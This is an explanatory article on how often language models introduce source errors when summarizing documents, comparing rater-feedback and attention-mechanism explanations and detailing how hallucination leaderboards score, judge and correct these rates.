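# Hallucination rates in document summarization across model size and post-training

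## Two explanations of source errors and what each predicts

A language model that summarizes a document sometimes writes a statement that the document contradicts or does not support. Researchers usually call such a statement a hallucination. The narrower term *source error* excludes false answers to questions about the world, where there is no document to check against. Source errors used to be the norm. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries that the systems of the day had written of BBC news articles. More than 70% contained at least one source error.

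Since then, models have grown, and developers now train them on human feedback before release. Either change could make source errors rarer. If errors become rarer because human raters catch them, they will persist wherever raters cannot check the text. If the reason is that larger models read their prompts better, errors should keep falling as models grow, including those that raters miss.

### One document, three summaries

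The document below paraphrases a news passage from Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much*, which analyzes a Chinese reasoning model's summarization errors.

> By 14 March, about 150 countries and territories had reported more than 150,000 cases. The disease had killed over 5,600 people, and more than 73,000 had recovered.

Here are three possible summaries of it:

- **Faithful:** Some 150 countries and territories had reported over 150,000 cases by 14 March, and more than 5,600 people had died.
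- **Contradiction:** There were over 150,000 cases by 14 March, and more than 73,000 people had died.
- **Unsupported addition:** Some 150 countries and territories had reported over 150,000 COVID-19 cases by 14 March.

A *contradiction* is a source error that conflicts with the document, such as using 73,000, the number of recoveries, as the figure for something else. An *unsupported addition* is a source error that the document neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. DeepSeek R1 added "COVID-19" when it summarized the original passage. The name is correct, and many human readers would have supplied it without noticing, but it isn't in the text. The faithful summary leaves out the recoveries and rewords the rest, and neither is a source error.

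The distinction comes from Maynez and colleagues, who called the two kinds *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system described his rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor, which was an intrinsic error because it misused material from the article. Another renamed Goldsmith "Nigel", which was extrinsic because it added something new. Their intrinsic class is slightly wider than contradiction, because it also includes claims built from the article's own words that the article neither confirms nor contradicts. Most of the errors they found were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were false, so a true addition like "COVID-19" was the exception in their data.

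Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as errors. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them where they improve a summary. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) counts any fact that the source does not entail, even a correct one. Unless a study counts otherwise, the *hallucination rate* is the share of summaries in which a *judge* (a person or another model) finds at least one source error of either kind. A model can lower this rate by declining hard documents, so it needs to be read beside the *answer rate*, the share of documents that the model summarizes instead of declining.

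### Four kinds of training

A *base model*, such as GPT-3 (released by OpenAI in 2020), is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. A base model that receives an article and a request for a summary may write the summary or continue the article, because both are plausible continuations. Researchers therefore often use *few-shot prompting*, which means putting a few articles with their summaries in the prompt so that another summary is the most likely continuation. *Post-training* is all further training of a base model.

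In *supervised fine-tuning*, people write example responses and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors. The model learns the faults of the examples as well as their strengths. The reference summaries of the BBC articles, for instance, were opening sentences by journalists, who often included true details that were missing from the rest of the article. A model trained on these sentences also learns to add details, but without the journalist's knowledge.

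*Preference training* uses judgments of which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score *r*. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *a* and a rejected response *b*, training minimizes

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) ),

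where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a rater would prefer *a*. Finally the language model practises on new prompts, and reinforcement learning pushes it toward responses with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the comparisons to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. With either method, a source error can now cost a response something, provided that the rater notices it.

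An *automatic reward* is a training signal that a program or another model computes, without a human rating each response. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) describes one that gives a response a score of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the evidence retrieved by a search, and 0 otherwise. A developer could train a summarizer the same way by using the source document instead of the retrieved evidence.

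### The rater-verification explanation

On this view, source errors become rarer because raters can see them. A rater who compares two summaries of the passage above checks the figure of 73,000 against the passage, sees that it refers to recoveries, and gives a lower rank to the summary that reports 73,000 deaths. After training on many such comparisons, the reward model gives low scores to summaries that depart from their source, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to avoid them.

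Raters are less likely to catch errors about the wider world. Suppose the same rater compares two short biographies of a little-known chemist. She has no document to check them against and may not have the time or means to research the claims, so she is likely to choose the version that reads better. The explanation therefore predicts that feedback training will remove far more source errors than false statements from memory.

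OpenAI co-founder John Schulman addressed errors about the wider world in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he said that raters may lack the information to verify a statement, and that RLHF rests on human approval, meaning "what's convincing, what sounds right". He was discussing factual claims in general. His remark naturally suggests that raters do catch errors when they have the document in front of them, but this is an inference. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives another reason errors from memory persist. Tests that grade only accuracy reward guessing over admitting ignorance. For example, a model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, but it has no chance if it declines to answer. A summarizer gains less from guessing because the answer is in its prompt.

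The best-known figure in favour of this explanation comes from Ouyang and colleagues, whose InstructGPT models made up information on tasks with a supplied text 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The way they collected ratings supports the explanation less well. They told raters to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness first only in the final evaluation. Summarization also accounted for just 4.2% of the prompts in the comparison data, and questions about a supplied text for another 2.6%. If training on ratings made the models stay with their sources, the effect must have come from a small part of the data or carried over from other tasks.

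GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, fits this explanation even less well. OpenAI's 2023 report on the model describes separate remedies for the two kinds of error. To reduce false claims about the world, OpenAI collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged, along with additional labeled comparisons. To reduce source errors, it had GPT-4 generate synthetic training data. OpenAI therefore used human judgment mainly for the errors that raters supposedly cannot check, and an automated process for those they supposedly can. Unless the developer has disclosed how it trained the model, a low hallucination rate in a model from 2023 or later is weak evidence that human raters reduced its errors. Experimenters can directly measure how often raters notice source errors.

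### The mechanistic explanation

The rival explanation is that summarizing a document and answering from memory rely on different parts of the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between *attention heads* and *feed-forward layers*. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is about to write. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, and researchers generally regard them as where a model stores facts from its training data. Summarizing should draw mainly on attention, because the model has to find the right place in the document, bring its content forward, and let that content outweigh stored knowledge. Answering a question from memory depends on the stored facts. If the two processes are separate, a model can be good at summarizing and bad at recalling facts, or the reverse.

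Predicting text trains a model to use its prompt, because the next word often depends on a name or number several paragraphs earlier. More capable base models should therefore make fewer source errors even before they are trained on human ratings. Maynez and colleagues suggested a rough version of this idea in 2020. They suspected that a model that understood the document poorly would make intrinsic errors, while a model that ignored the document would behave like a free text generator and make extrinsic ones. In their tests, models that started from pretrained text predictors were the most faithful.

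#### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, went looking for the heads that do the copying. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long and unrelated text, asked a question that only the needle answers, and tracked every head while the model wrote its reply. A head copies a token when the input token that receives most of its attention lies in the needle and is the same token that the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is

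(needle tokens that the head copies) ÷ (all tokens in the needle),

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Over roughly 600 trials per model, only about 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1. Wu and colleagues call these *retrieval heads*.

The researchers then disabled 50 retrieval heads in each model, and every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Disabling random heads did much less damage. In one test, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Without its retrieval heads, the model wrote a fluent sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Disabling retrieval heads also cut the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by as much as 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. It made hardly any difference on standard knowledge and reasoning tests that the model answered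 without writing out steps. This contrast is the clearest sign that reading and recall depend on different parts of a model.

Retrieval heads also exist before post-training. Wu and colleagues found that head scores in a base model correlate above 0.8 with those in its tuned descendants, and below 0.1 with those in models from other families. Chat tuning thus appears to leave the copying mechanism mostly intact. The share of retrieval heads stayed near 5% across models of 6 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so if larger models make fewer source errors, a larger share of these heads is not the reason. The prediction that larger base models make fewer source errors is an extrapolation from this work, and only measuring summaries from models of several sizes can test it.

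#### From needles to summaries

Copying a hidden sentence is very different from summarizing, where a good response rewords its source. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the strict copying test may miss heads that retrieve by meaning. Other studies support this. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) separates heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy whole concepts, which are needed for paraphrasing, and reports large drops in accuracy when the concept heads are removed. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identifies "contextual heads", which govern how much attention a model pays to its context. In one small Llama model, only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Faithful summarizing probably relies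 on several such groups, so a study that disables only one of them will understate their combined effect.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, came closer to the real task. They ran Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses to supplied texts, including news summaries, in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations. They scored each attention head by how closely the model's output matched, in meaning, the text that the head attended to, and each feed-forward layer by how far it shifted the prediction of the next word. In responses with hallucinations, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had lower scores than in truthful ones, and the later feed-forward layers had higher scores. To test for cause and effect, they added noise to the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward layers they suspected. Both changes disturbed the model's predictions of truthful responses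 more than the same changes to other components did.

Attention heads sometimes attended to the wrong part of the source, but more often they found the right content and the model failed to carry it through to the output, while stored knowledge influenced the response. Reading from the source and recalling stored knowledge may be distinct routes, but in this model they competed within a single response, so a source error can come partly from failing to use the source and partly from relying too much on recall.

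Other evidence for separate routes comes from question answering. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares tasks that require stored knowledge with tasks that require the context, and finds that they activate different heads in every model tested except one. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested a common error detector that asks a model the same question ten times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. It worked well when the model lacked a fact, since invented answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hajji and colleagues call these errors "extrinsic", but Maynez and colleagues use the term differently. The detector did poorly when the model mishandled a supplied passage, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake. For Qwen-2.5-7B, on passages that contradicted themselves, the detector scored 0.47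 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while a method that tracked attention to the input scored 0.72.

#### Complications from 2026

According to *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026), a translation system that hallucinates has usually stopped attending to its source, whereas a summarizer that hallucinates often attends to the right words but infers more than they support. "COVID-19" is an error of the second kind, and better copying would not obviously prevent it.

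*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which also draws on RAGTruth, shows how a model can represent the evidence internally and still not use it. The researchers changed only the evidence in a prompt, recorded how the model's internal state shifted, and added that shift to a run on the altered prompt. This restored the original behaviour in 81% of cases on average across three models, so the evidence was present in a usable form. Its effect on the next word's score is the sum of many small contributions from attention. Each contribution is the product of how far the attention output changes, how sensitive the word's score is to changes in that output, and how closely the directions of the two align. If the contributions are small or cancel each other out, the model writes something else.

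*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares how much attention base and post-trained models give to earlier occurrences of a repeated word. Base models consistently gave them extra attention. Among the post-trained Qwen2.5 models, this attention fell as size increased, and the largest model gave them less than chance would predict. Repeated words are far simpler than documents, but the result weakens the assumptions that post-training leaves a model's copying mechanism unchanged and that greater size can only improve it.

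### What each explanation predicts

Four comparisons can pull the two explanations apart.

| Comparison | Rater-verification explanation | Mechanistic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Base models of different sizes | Little fall with size, since no rater has marked any error down | A fall with size, clearest for contradictions |
| Base against post-trained model of the same size | A large fall, and larger for source errors than for errors from memory | Little change once both models follow the instruction |
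| Supervised fine-tuning against preference training | Most of the fall arrives with preference training | Similar rates after either stage |
| Short against long sources | Post-training helps less with long sources, which raters cannot check in full | Errors rise with length before and after post-training, and less steeply in more capable models |

Both explanations allow for more errors on long sources, so a higher error rate on long documents can't distinguish between them. Measuring the gap between base and post-trained models is more useful, because the gap should narrow as documents get longer if raters are responsible for the higher rate. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) links performance on long texts to how well training adapts the retrieval heads, which would make reading ability the limit regardless of what raters do.

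The prediction for size is also less firm than it looks in the table. Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, suggest that larger models depend less on the context because they have accumulated more knowledge. A larger model might then contradict the source less often, for example by misreading fewer numbers, but add more unsupported background. A single hallucination rate would not show either change.

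Even a clean result in one row of the table would not be proof. Suppose the hallucination rate halves after post-training. The base model may have ignored the request and continued the article with an invented paragraph, which a judge would rightly mark as full of unsupported additions. The rate could then have fallen because post-training taught the model what a summary is, even if raters never noticed an error. Few-shot prompting reduces this problem but does not remove it. Changes in style could also lower the rate, since post-trained models may write shorter summaries, with fewer chances for error, or stay closer to the wording of the source. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) hypothesizes that copying by itself keeps stored knowledge out of the output.

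A fall in source errors with model size is just as ambiguous. Larger base models follow worked examples better, encode more information about the document's subject, and have often trained on more or cleaner text. Any of these could lower the error rate without an improvement in the attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Identifying the mechanism would require an intervention, such as disabling these retrieval heads in a small and a large model and counting the source errors in their summaries.

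The two explanations can also both be true, because one describes a source of pressure on the model and the other the parts that respond to it. Raters who mark down unfaithful summaries might lower the hallucination rate by training the model to give more weight to what its retrieval heads have already found.

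## How a hallucination rate is scored and corrected

A published hallucination rate depends on much besides the model that wrote the summaries. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, at 1.5%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported 15.85% for GPT-4o on FaithJudge, another Vectara leaderboard. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search has found.) The two leaderboards use different documents and judges. A model's rate can also fall because it declines difficult documents, writes less or copies more, so a drop from 3% to 1% does not necessarily mean that it interprets documents more accurately.

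### From a summary to a score

Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a customer's own documents, gives every model on its leaderboard the same documents and prompt. For the current version, from late 2025, it collected more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to law. The prompt restricts the model to the passage ("Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge"), caps the summary at 20% of the passage's length, and provides a sentence to use when declining. A classifier called HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, then scores each summary against its passage from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the passage fully supports the summary. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the number of these summaries divided by the number of documents the model summarized, which excludes any it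 declined.

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announced an upgrade of the classifier, gives the example of a short description of the film *Boyhood* that named neither its director nor its writer. The summary said that Richard Linklater directed the film and that he and Vanessa Taylor wrote it. The first open version of HHEM scored this summary 0.98, a clear pass, while HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, but HHEM is meant to check the summary only against the passage. Because the same summary got such different scores, hallucination rates measured before and after a classifier upgrade are not comparable.

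Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses general-purpose models as judges. It contains 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Some ask for a summary, others for an answer to a question or a rewritten text. The judges first check whether a response does what the user asked. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports that reply, but it doesn't explain the fall. If all the judges reject a response as unhelpful, it counts as inaccurate. Otherwise each judge checks the claims against the document, and one unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate. The final score is the share of accurate responses, averaged over the judges.

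The original judges were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used three because models tend to score their own writing higher, by 3.23% on average in their tests. Disqualifying unhelpful responses lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Version 2, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), kept the requests and the two steps but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed the judges' instructions.

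Human annotators are the reference for all these automatic judges. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, took passages from Vectara's old leaderboard and kept those on which five automatic detectors disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then marked suspect phrases in 750 summaries, written by ten models about 75 passages. They chose between three labels:

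- **Unwanted:** a contradiction, or an addition that is neither supported by the passage nor true.
- **Benign:** an addition that the passage does not support but that common knowledge or logic does, such as "COVID-19" in the earlier example.
- **Questionable:** a phrase that some readers would call a hallucination and others would not.

A summary takes the worst label that any of its phrases received.

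Annotation on this scale is too slow to repeat for every new model, so Tamber and colleagues reuse existing annotations in their method, FaithJudge. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, receives a new summary together with older summaries of the same article. The older summaries come with the annotators' labels, the faulty phrases they marked and the matching parts of the article. These give the judge examples of the mistakes that summaries of that article tend to contain. The method works only on articles that people have already annotated. FaithJudge also counts a response as hallucinated if it fails to do the task at all.

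HALOGEN (Ravichander et al.) uses GPT-3.5 to split each summary into separate facts and check each one against the article. The hallucination score is the average share of a summary's facts that the article does not support. GPT-4 scored 3% on news summaries, which is much worse than having errors in 3% of summaries. If a summary contains ten facts and each has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, of summaries contain at least one error.

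| Measure | Judge | Declined or unhelpful answers | True additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | HHEM classifier | Left out if declined | Count as errors |
| FACTS Grounding | Two or three models | Count as inaccurate | Count as errors |
| FaithBench | Human annotators | — | Separate label (benign) |
| FaithJudge | One model with annotated examples | Count as hallucinated | Flagged in 34 of 84 test cases |
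| HALOGEN | GPT-3.5, fact by fact | Reported separately | Count as errors |

### Why GPT-4o has two rates

FaithJudge covers four sets of material, and only two of them are summaries. GPT-4o's 15.85% breaks down as follows.

| Task | Hallucinated responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of FaithBench passages | 29 of 72 | 40.3% |
| Summaries of RAGTruth news articles | 15 of 150 | 10.0% |
| Answers to questions from RAGTruth passages | 7 of 139 | 5.0% |
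| Business descriptions written from RAGTruth data | 30 of 150 | 20.0% |

The extra tasks explain none of the gap between the leaderboards. With summaries alone, GPT-4o's FaithJudge rate rises to 44 of 222, or 19.8%.

The choice of documents explains much more. FaithBench consists of passages on which the detectors had disagreed. Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources on which at least one of six earlier models had hallucinated. Vectara's old leaderboard contained some passages designed to trick models, but most of its documents were ordinary short news articles. A model should therefore do worse on FaithJudge's documents, even if both leaderboards used a perfect judge.

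The judges must account for some of the gap too, because FaithBench's passages come from the leaderboard on which GPT-4o scored 1.5%. Human annotators found unwanted errors in 30 of GPT-4o's summaries of those 75 passages, or 40%. The old leaderboard had 1,000 documents, so these 30 summaries alone would put the rate at 3%, twice the published figure, even if the other 925 had no errors. This calculation is rough because the two counts may come from different versions of GPT-4o, and because each summary was given the worst label any annotator chose, which is a stricter standard than most readers would apply. Still, HHEM appears to have passed many summaries that specialists rejected.

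### How often the judges are wrong

A judge can miss a hallucinated summary or wrongly flag a faithful one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated summaries it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of faithful summaries it passes. The average of the two is its *balanced accuracy*, which is 50% for a judge that guesses at random.

A judge can have high accuracy and still miss almost every ungrounded response. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for each judge on responses that people had labelled, most of which were grounded in their documents. With one prompt, GPT-4o matched the human labels 84% of the time but caught less than 2% of the ungrounded responses. With another, it caught 82% of them but also rejected 39% of the grounded ones. A judge's error rates therefore depend on its prompt as well as its model.

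The next table shows how the judges used for the main measures performed in their developers' tests. Some figures are calculated from the published ones. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports the company's own tests of HHEM-2.3, the classifier it uses for its current leaderboard and sells access to.

| Judge | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.3 | Summaries of shorter meeting transcripts | 59% | 97% |
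| HHEM-2.3 | Summaries of longer meeting transcripts | 73% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | FACTS Grounding, version 1 | 44% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | FACTS Grounding, version 1 | 55% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | FACTS Grounding, version 1 | 68% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | 68% | 73% |
| FaithJudge | FaithBench summaries | 81% | 87% |

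The rows come from different test sets, so they cannot be used to rank the judges. The share of errors the judges missed ranged from about a fifth to more than half.

On FaithBench, detectors without annotated examples did far worse. The best one, which used GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.31%. (The paper's preprint gave about 58%, a figure that still circulates.) HHEM-2.1 scored 55%, close to guessing. For most detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that they had labeled consistent. These figures understate how well the detectors do on ordinary documents, because Bao and colleagues chose passages that confuse detectors, using an open version of HHEM to help select them. Tamber and colleagues tested a range of detectors on four collections, including FaithBench, and the best averaged just under 78%.

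FaithJudge's advantage comes from its annotated examples. Without them, o3-mini reached at most 69% on FaithBench. With nine annotated summaries of the same article in its prompt, it reached 84%, flagging 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and passing 176 of 203 consistent ones. As Tamber and colleagues added examples, sensitivity rose and specificity fell only slightly. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was also closer to the annotators' ranking than that of Vectara's old leaderboard. Counting all three labels, FaithJudge put six pairs of models in the wrong order, while the old leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order.

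Human labels are not a perfect standard either. When FaithBench's annotators worked alone in the first round, their agreement could be as low as 0, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their differences, agreement reached 0.749 when the classes were consistent and unwanted, but only 0.582 when questionable cases were a separate class. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some wrong labels in the data, so a judge model that disagrees with the annotators is sometimes right.

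Judges may also become less sensitive as the models they judge improve. On the test set for version 1 of FACTS Grounding, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 44% of ungrounded responses and GPT-4o caught 68%. Cheng and colleagues tested both again with the version 1 prompt on a new set of responses, and their results imply rates of 15% and 29%. Newer models may make subtler mistakes, or the new set may have been harder. If the mistakes are subtler, scores from a judge kept in use for years will overstate progress.

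### Correcting for the judge

The effect of these mistakes on a hallucination rate follows from a short formula. If *t* is the true rate,

observed rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*).

The first term is the hallucinated summaries that the judge catches, and the second is the faithful ones that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. At a true hallucination rate of 3%, it correctly flags 2.1% of all summaries and wrongly flags another 2.9%, for an observed rate of 5.0%. At a true rate of 1%, it correctly flags 0.7% and wrongly flags 3.0%, for an observed rate of 3.7%. The observed rate therefore falls by only about a quarter when the true rate falls by two-thirds. In both cases, most of the flagged summaries are faithful.

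Solving for the true rate gives

*t* = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The divisor is the fraction of the true difference between two models' hallucination rates that remains in their observed rates. It equals twice the detector's balanced accuracy, minus one. For FaithJudge on FaithBench it is 0.68, so a true gap of 10 points is observed as about 7. For HHEM-2.3 on meeting transcripts it is between 0.56 and 0.72. For the best unaided detector on FaithBench it is 0.25, so a true gap of 10 points is observed as 2.5.

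On Vectara's current leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with a rate of 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro with 13.6%, about four times as high. If HHEM-2.3 performed as it did on the shorter transcripts, the corrected rates are 1.0% and 19.4%, which differ by a factor of about twenty. If it performed as it did on the longer ones, they are 2.9% and 17.2%, which differ by a factor of about six. Gemini 3 Pro has the higher rate under either assumption, but the size of the gap depends on which assumption is used.

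#### Where the correction fails

The correction formula can rarely be checked against human labels, but FaithJudge makes this possible. It flagged 40.3% of GPT-4o's summaries of FaithBench passages. Correcting that figure with FaithJudge's measured sensitivity and specificity gives 39.7%, and human annotators had marked 40% as unwanted. The match is partly luck, because FaithJudge's misses and false alarms cancel out when the true rate is near 42%.

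The same correction fails on the RAGTruth news articles. FaithJudge flagged 10% of GPT-4o's summaries there, which is less than the 13% of faithful summaries that it flags by mistake on FaithBench, so the formula gives a negative rate. On version 2 of FACTS Grounding, the judges marked 63.8% of the responses from OpenAI's o3 as inaccurate, and correcting that figure with the two judges' average sensitivity and specificity gives a rate above 100%. Judges evidently make different mistakes on different documents and with different models, so a sensitivity measured on one collection may not hold for another.

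The observed rate limits how often a judge can raise false alarms. GPT-4o's 1.5% on the old leaderboard means that HHEM wrongly flagged at most about 1.5% of its faithful summaries, so its specificity was at least 98.5%. The true rate could be close to zero if every flag was a mistake, or 1.5% divided by the sensitivity if none was. The sensitivity is uncertain because sources disagree about which version was the judge. Vectara names the commercial HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues name the open version. In Vectara's tests on RAGTruth summaries, the open version caught at most 38% of hallucinated summaries, which would allow a true rate of up to 4%. The newer HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76%, and a judge with that sensitivity would lower the limit to 2%.

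At such low rates, specificity is the hard quantity to measure precisely. The FaithJudge figure of 87% is based on 203 summaries and has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Dividing by 0.68 widens that to about 7 points in the corrected rate, which is far too imprecise to distinguish 3% from 1%. To measure a specificity of 98% to within half a point, researchers would have to check about 3,000 faithful summaries by hand. Having people read the flagged summaries takes less work. On the old leaderboard, GPT-4o had about a dozen. The readers would also need to check a random sample of the summaries that passed, to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

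#### When two models need different corrections

Comparing models with one judge is reliable only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for each model. Suppose a small and a large model both hallucinate in 10% of summaries, and the judge never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80% of the small model's crude errors but only 50% of the large model's subtle ones, the observed rates are 8% and 5%. The large model then appears to hallucinate less only because the judge misses more of its errors.

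There is some evidence that a judge's sensitivity varies with the model that wrote the summary. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models than annotators had labelled unwanted. Judges that favour their own writing would distort a comparison in a similar way. A single sensitivity for the judge is therefore not enough to test whether size or post-training lowers the hallucination rate, and the most useful check is a set of human labels on summaries from every model in the comparison.

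### Correcting for refusals

On its old leaderboard, Vectara scored every model on the same 831 of 1,000 documents, the ones all the models had summarized. On the current one, it scores each model on whichever documents that model summarized, so declining hard documents can lower a model's rate.

The answer rate sets limits on the distortion. If a model answers a share *a* of the documents and hallucinates in a share *h* of those answers, its rate over all the documents would lie between

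*a* × *h* and *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*).

The lower limit assumes that every missing summary would have been faithful, and the upper that every one would have contained an error.

Snowflake Arctic, an open model from the data company Snowflake, is an extreme case because it answered only 62.7% of the documents on Vectara's current leaderboard. In March 2026 the leaderboard listed its hallucination rate as 4.3%, which covers only the documents it answered. Its rate over all the documents would be 2.7% if it hallucinated on none of the rest and 40% if it hallucinated on every one, though neither is likely. If it hallucinated three times as often on the unanswered documents, the overall rate would be 7.5%. There is reason to suspect a higher rate on those documents, since Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of long and technical articles, which models are also more likely to leave unanswered.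 On the old leaderboard, which used short articles, Arctic answered everything and scored 3.0%.

A model's overall hallucination rate is uncertain even when it answers most of the documents. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models on its new leaderboard included only models that had answered at least 95% of the documents. A model that answered exactly 95% and hallucinated in 3.3% of its answers could have an overall rate anywhere from 3.1% to 8.1%, depending on how often it would have hallucinated on the rest.

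Ravichander and colleagues give a declined summary a score of zero instead of excluding it. Their utility score is the share of supported facts, averaged over all the prompts. Falcon 40B, for example, summarized 90% of the articles and got 14% of the facts in those summaries wrong, so its utility was 0.77. This treats declining as equal to getting every fact wrong, which suits only some uses. When comparing a base model with its post-trained version, it is simpler to count only the documents that both summarized. Post-training can teach a model to decline, and excluding the declined documents from only that model's score would make it look as if the model had become better at reading.

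### Correcting for length and copying

If each statement in a summary has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 4.9% in a summary with five statements, 9.6% in one with ten and 18.2% in one with twenty, even though the model is equally reliable per statement.

Adjusting for summary length can change a comparison between models. On Vectara's old leaderboard, Claude 4 Sonnet had a rate of 4.5% with summaries averaging 116 words, and Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B had 3.7% with 64 words. Per hundred words, that is about 3.9% for Claude and 5.8% for Gemma, so the order reverses. The adjustment is crude because it ignores the judge's mistakes and treats all words as equally likely to be hallucinated. Length is also far from the only cause of high rates. Flan-T5-large, an older Google model, averaged only 21 words and still hallucinated in 18.3% of its summaries.

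Summary length matters particularly when comparing short and long sources. Vectara's current prompt allows a summary of up to 20% of the passage, which is 40 words for a 200-word article and 1,000 words for a 5,000-word one. Vectara found that hallucination rates rise with article length, but some of that rise could come from the longer summaries, even if the model handles long articles as well as short ones. A fixed word limit for every document would remove this ambiguity.

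A developer can also lower the hallucination rate by training a model to copy, because a summary made of sentences lifted from the source neither contradicts it nor adds to it. Vectara concedes this, as do Tamber and colleagues. Vectara argues that a model that only copied would do badly at everything else, and that users should measure the quality of summaries separately. This answers the worry about deliberate cheating, but not the problem of one model copying somewhat more than another.

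Consider two models that write three-sentence summaries. Each makes errors in 5% of the sentences it rewords and none of the sentences it copies. The first rewords all three sentences and hallucinates in 14.3% of its summaries. The second copies two sentences and rewords one, so it hallucinates in 5%. The two models are equally good at rewording, which requires keeping track of who did what to whom while changing the words.

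The 20% cap prevents a model from returning the whole article, but the model can still copy the opening sentences, which often make a passable summary of a news article. To separate copying from understanding, a researcher can measure how much of each summary is copied, for instance as the share of its four-word sequences that also appear in the source, and compare models only where that share is similar. If a post-trained model hallucinates less than its base model at the same level of copying, the difference is harder to attribute to style.

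### Which errors the rate counts

Most of these measures combine contradictions and unsupported additions into one number. To find out which is more common, Ravichander and colleagues manually examined 100 statements that GPT-3.5 had flagged in summaries by the better models in their study. In 83% of them, the summarizing model had gotten something in the article wrong, often by naming the wrong person or thing or misstating what happened. In the other 17%, it had added outside facts. Additions were the majority in the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, but those systems had learned to do this from the reference summaries in their training data, so the change may be due as much to training data as to better models.

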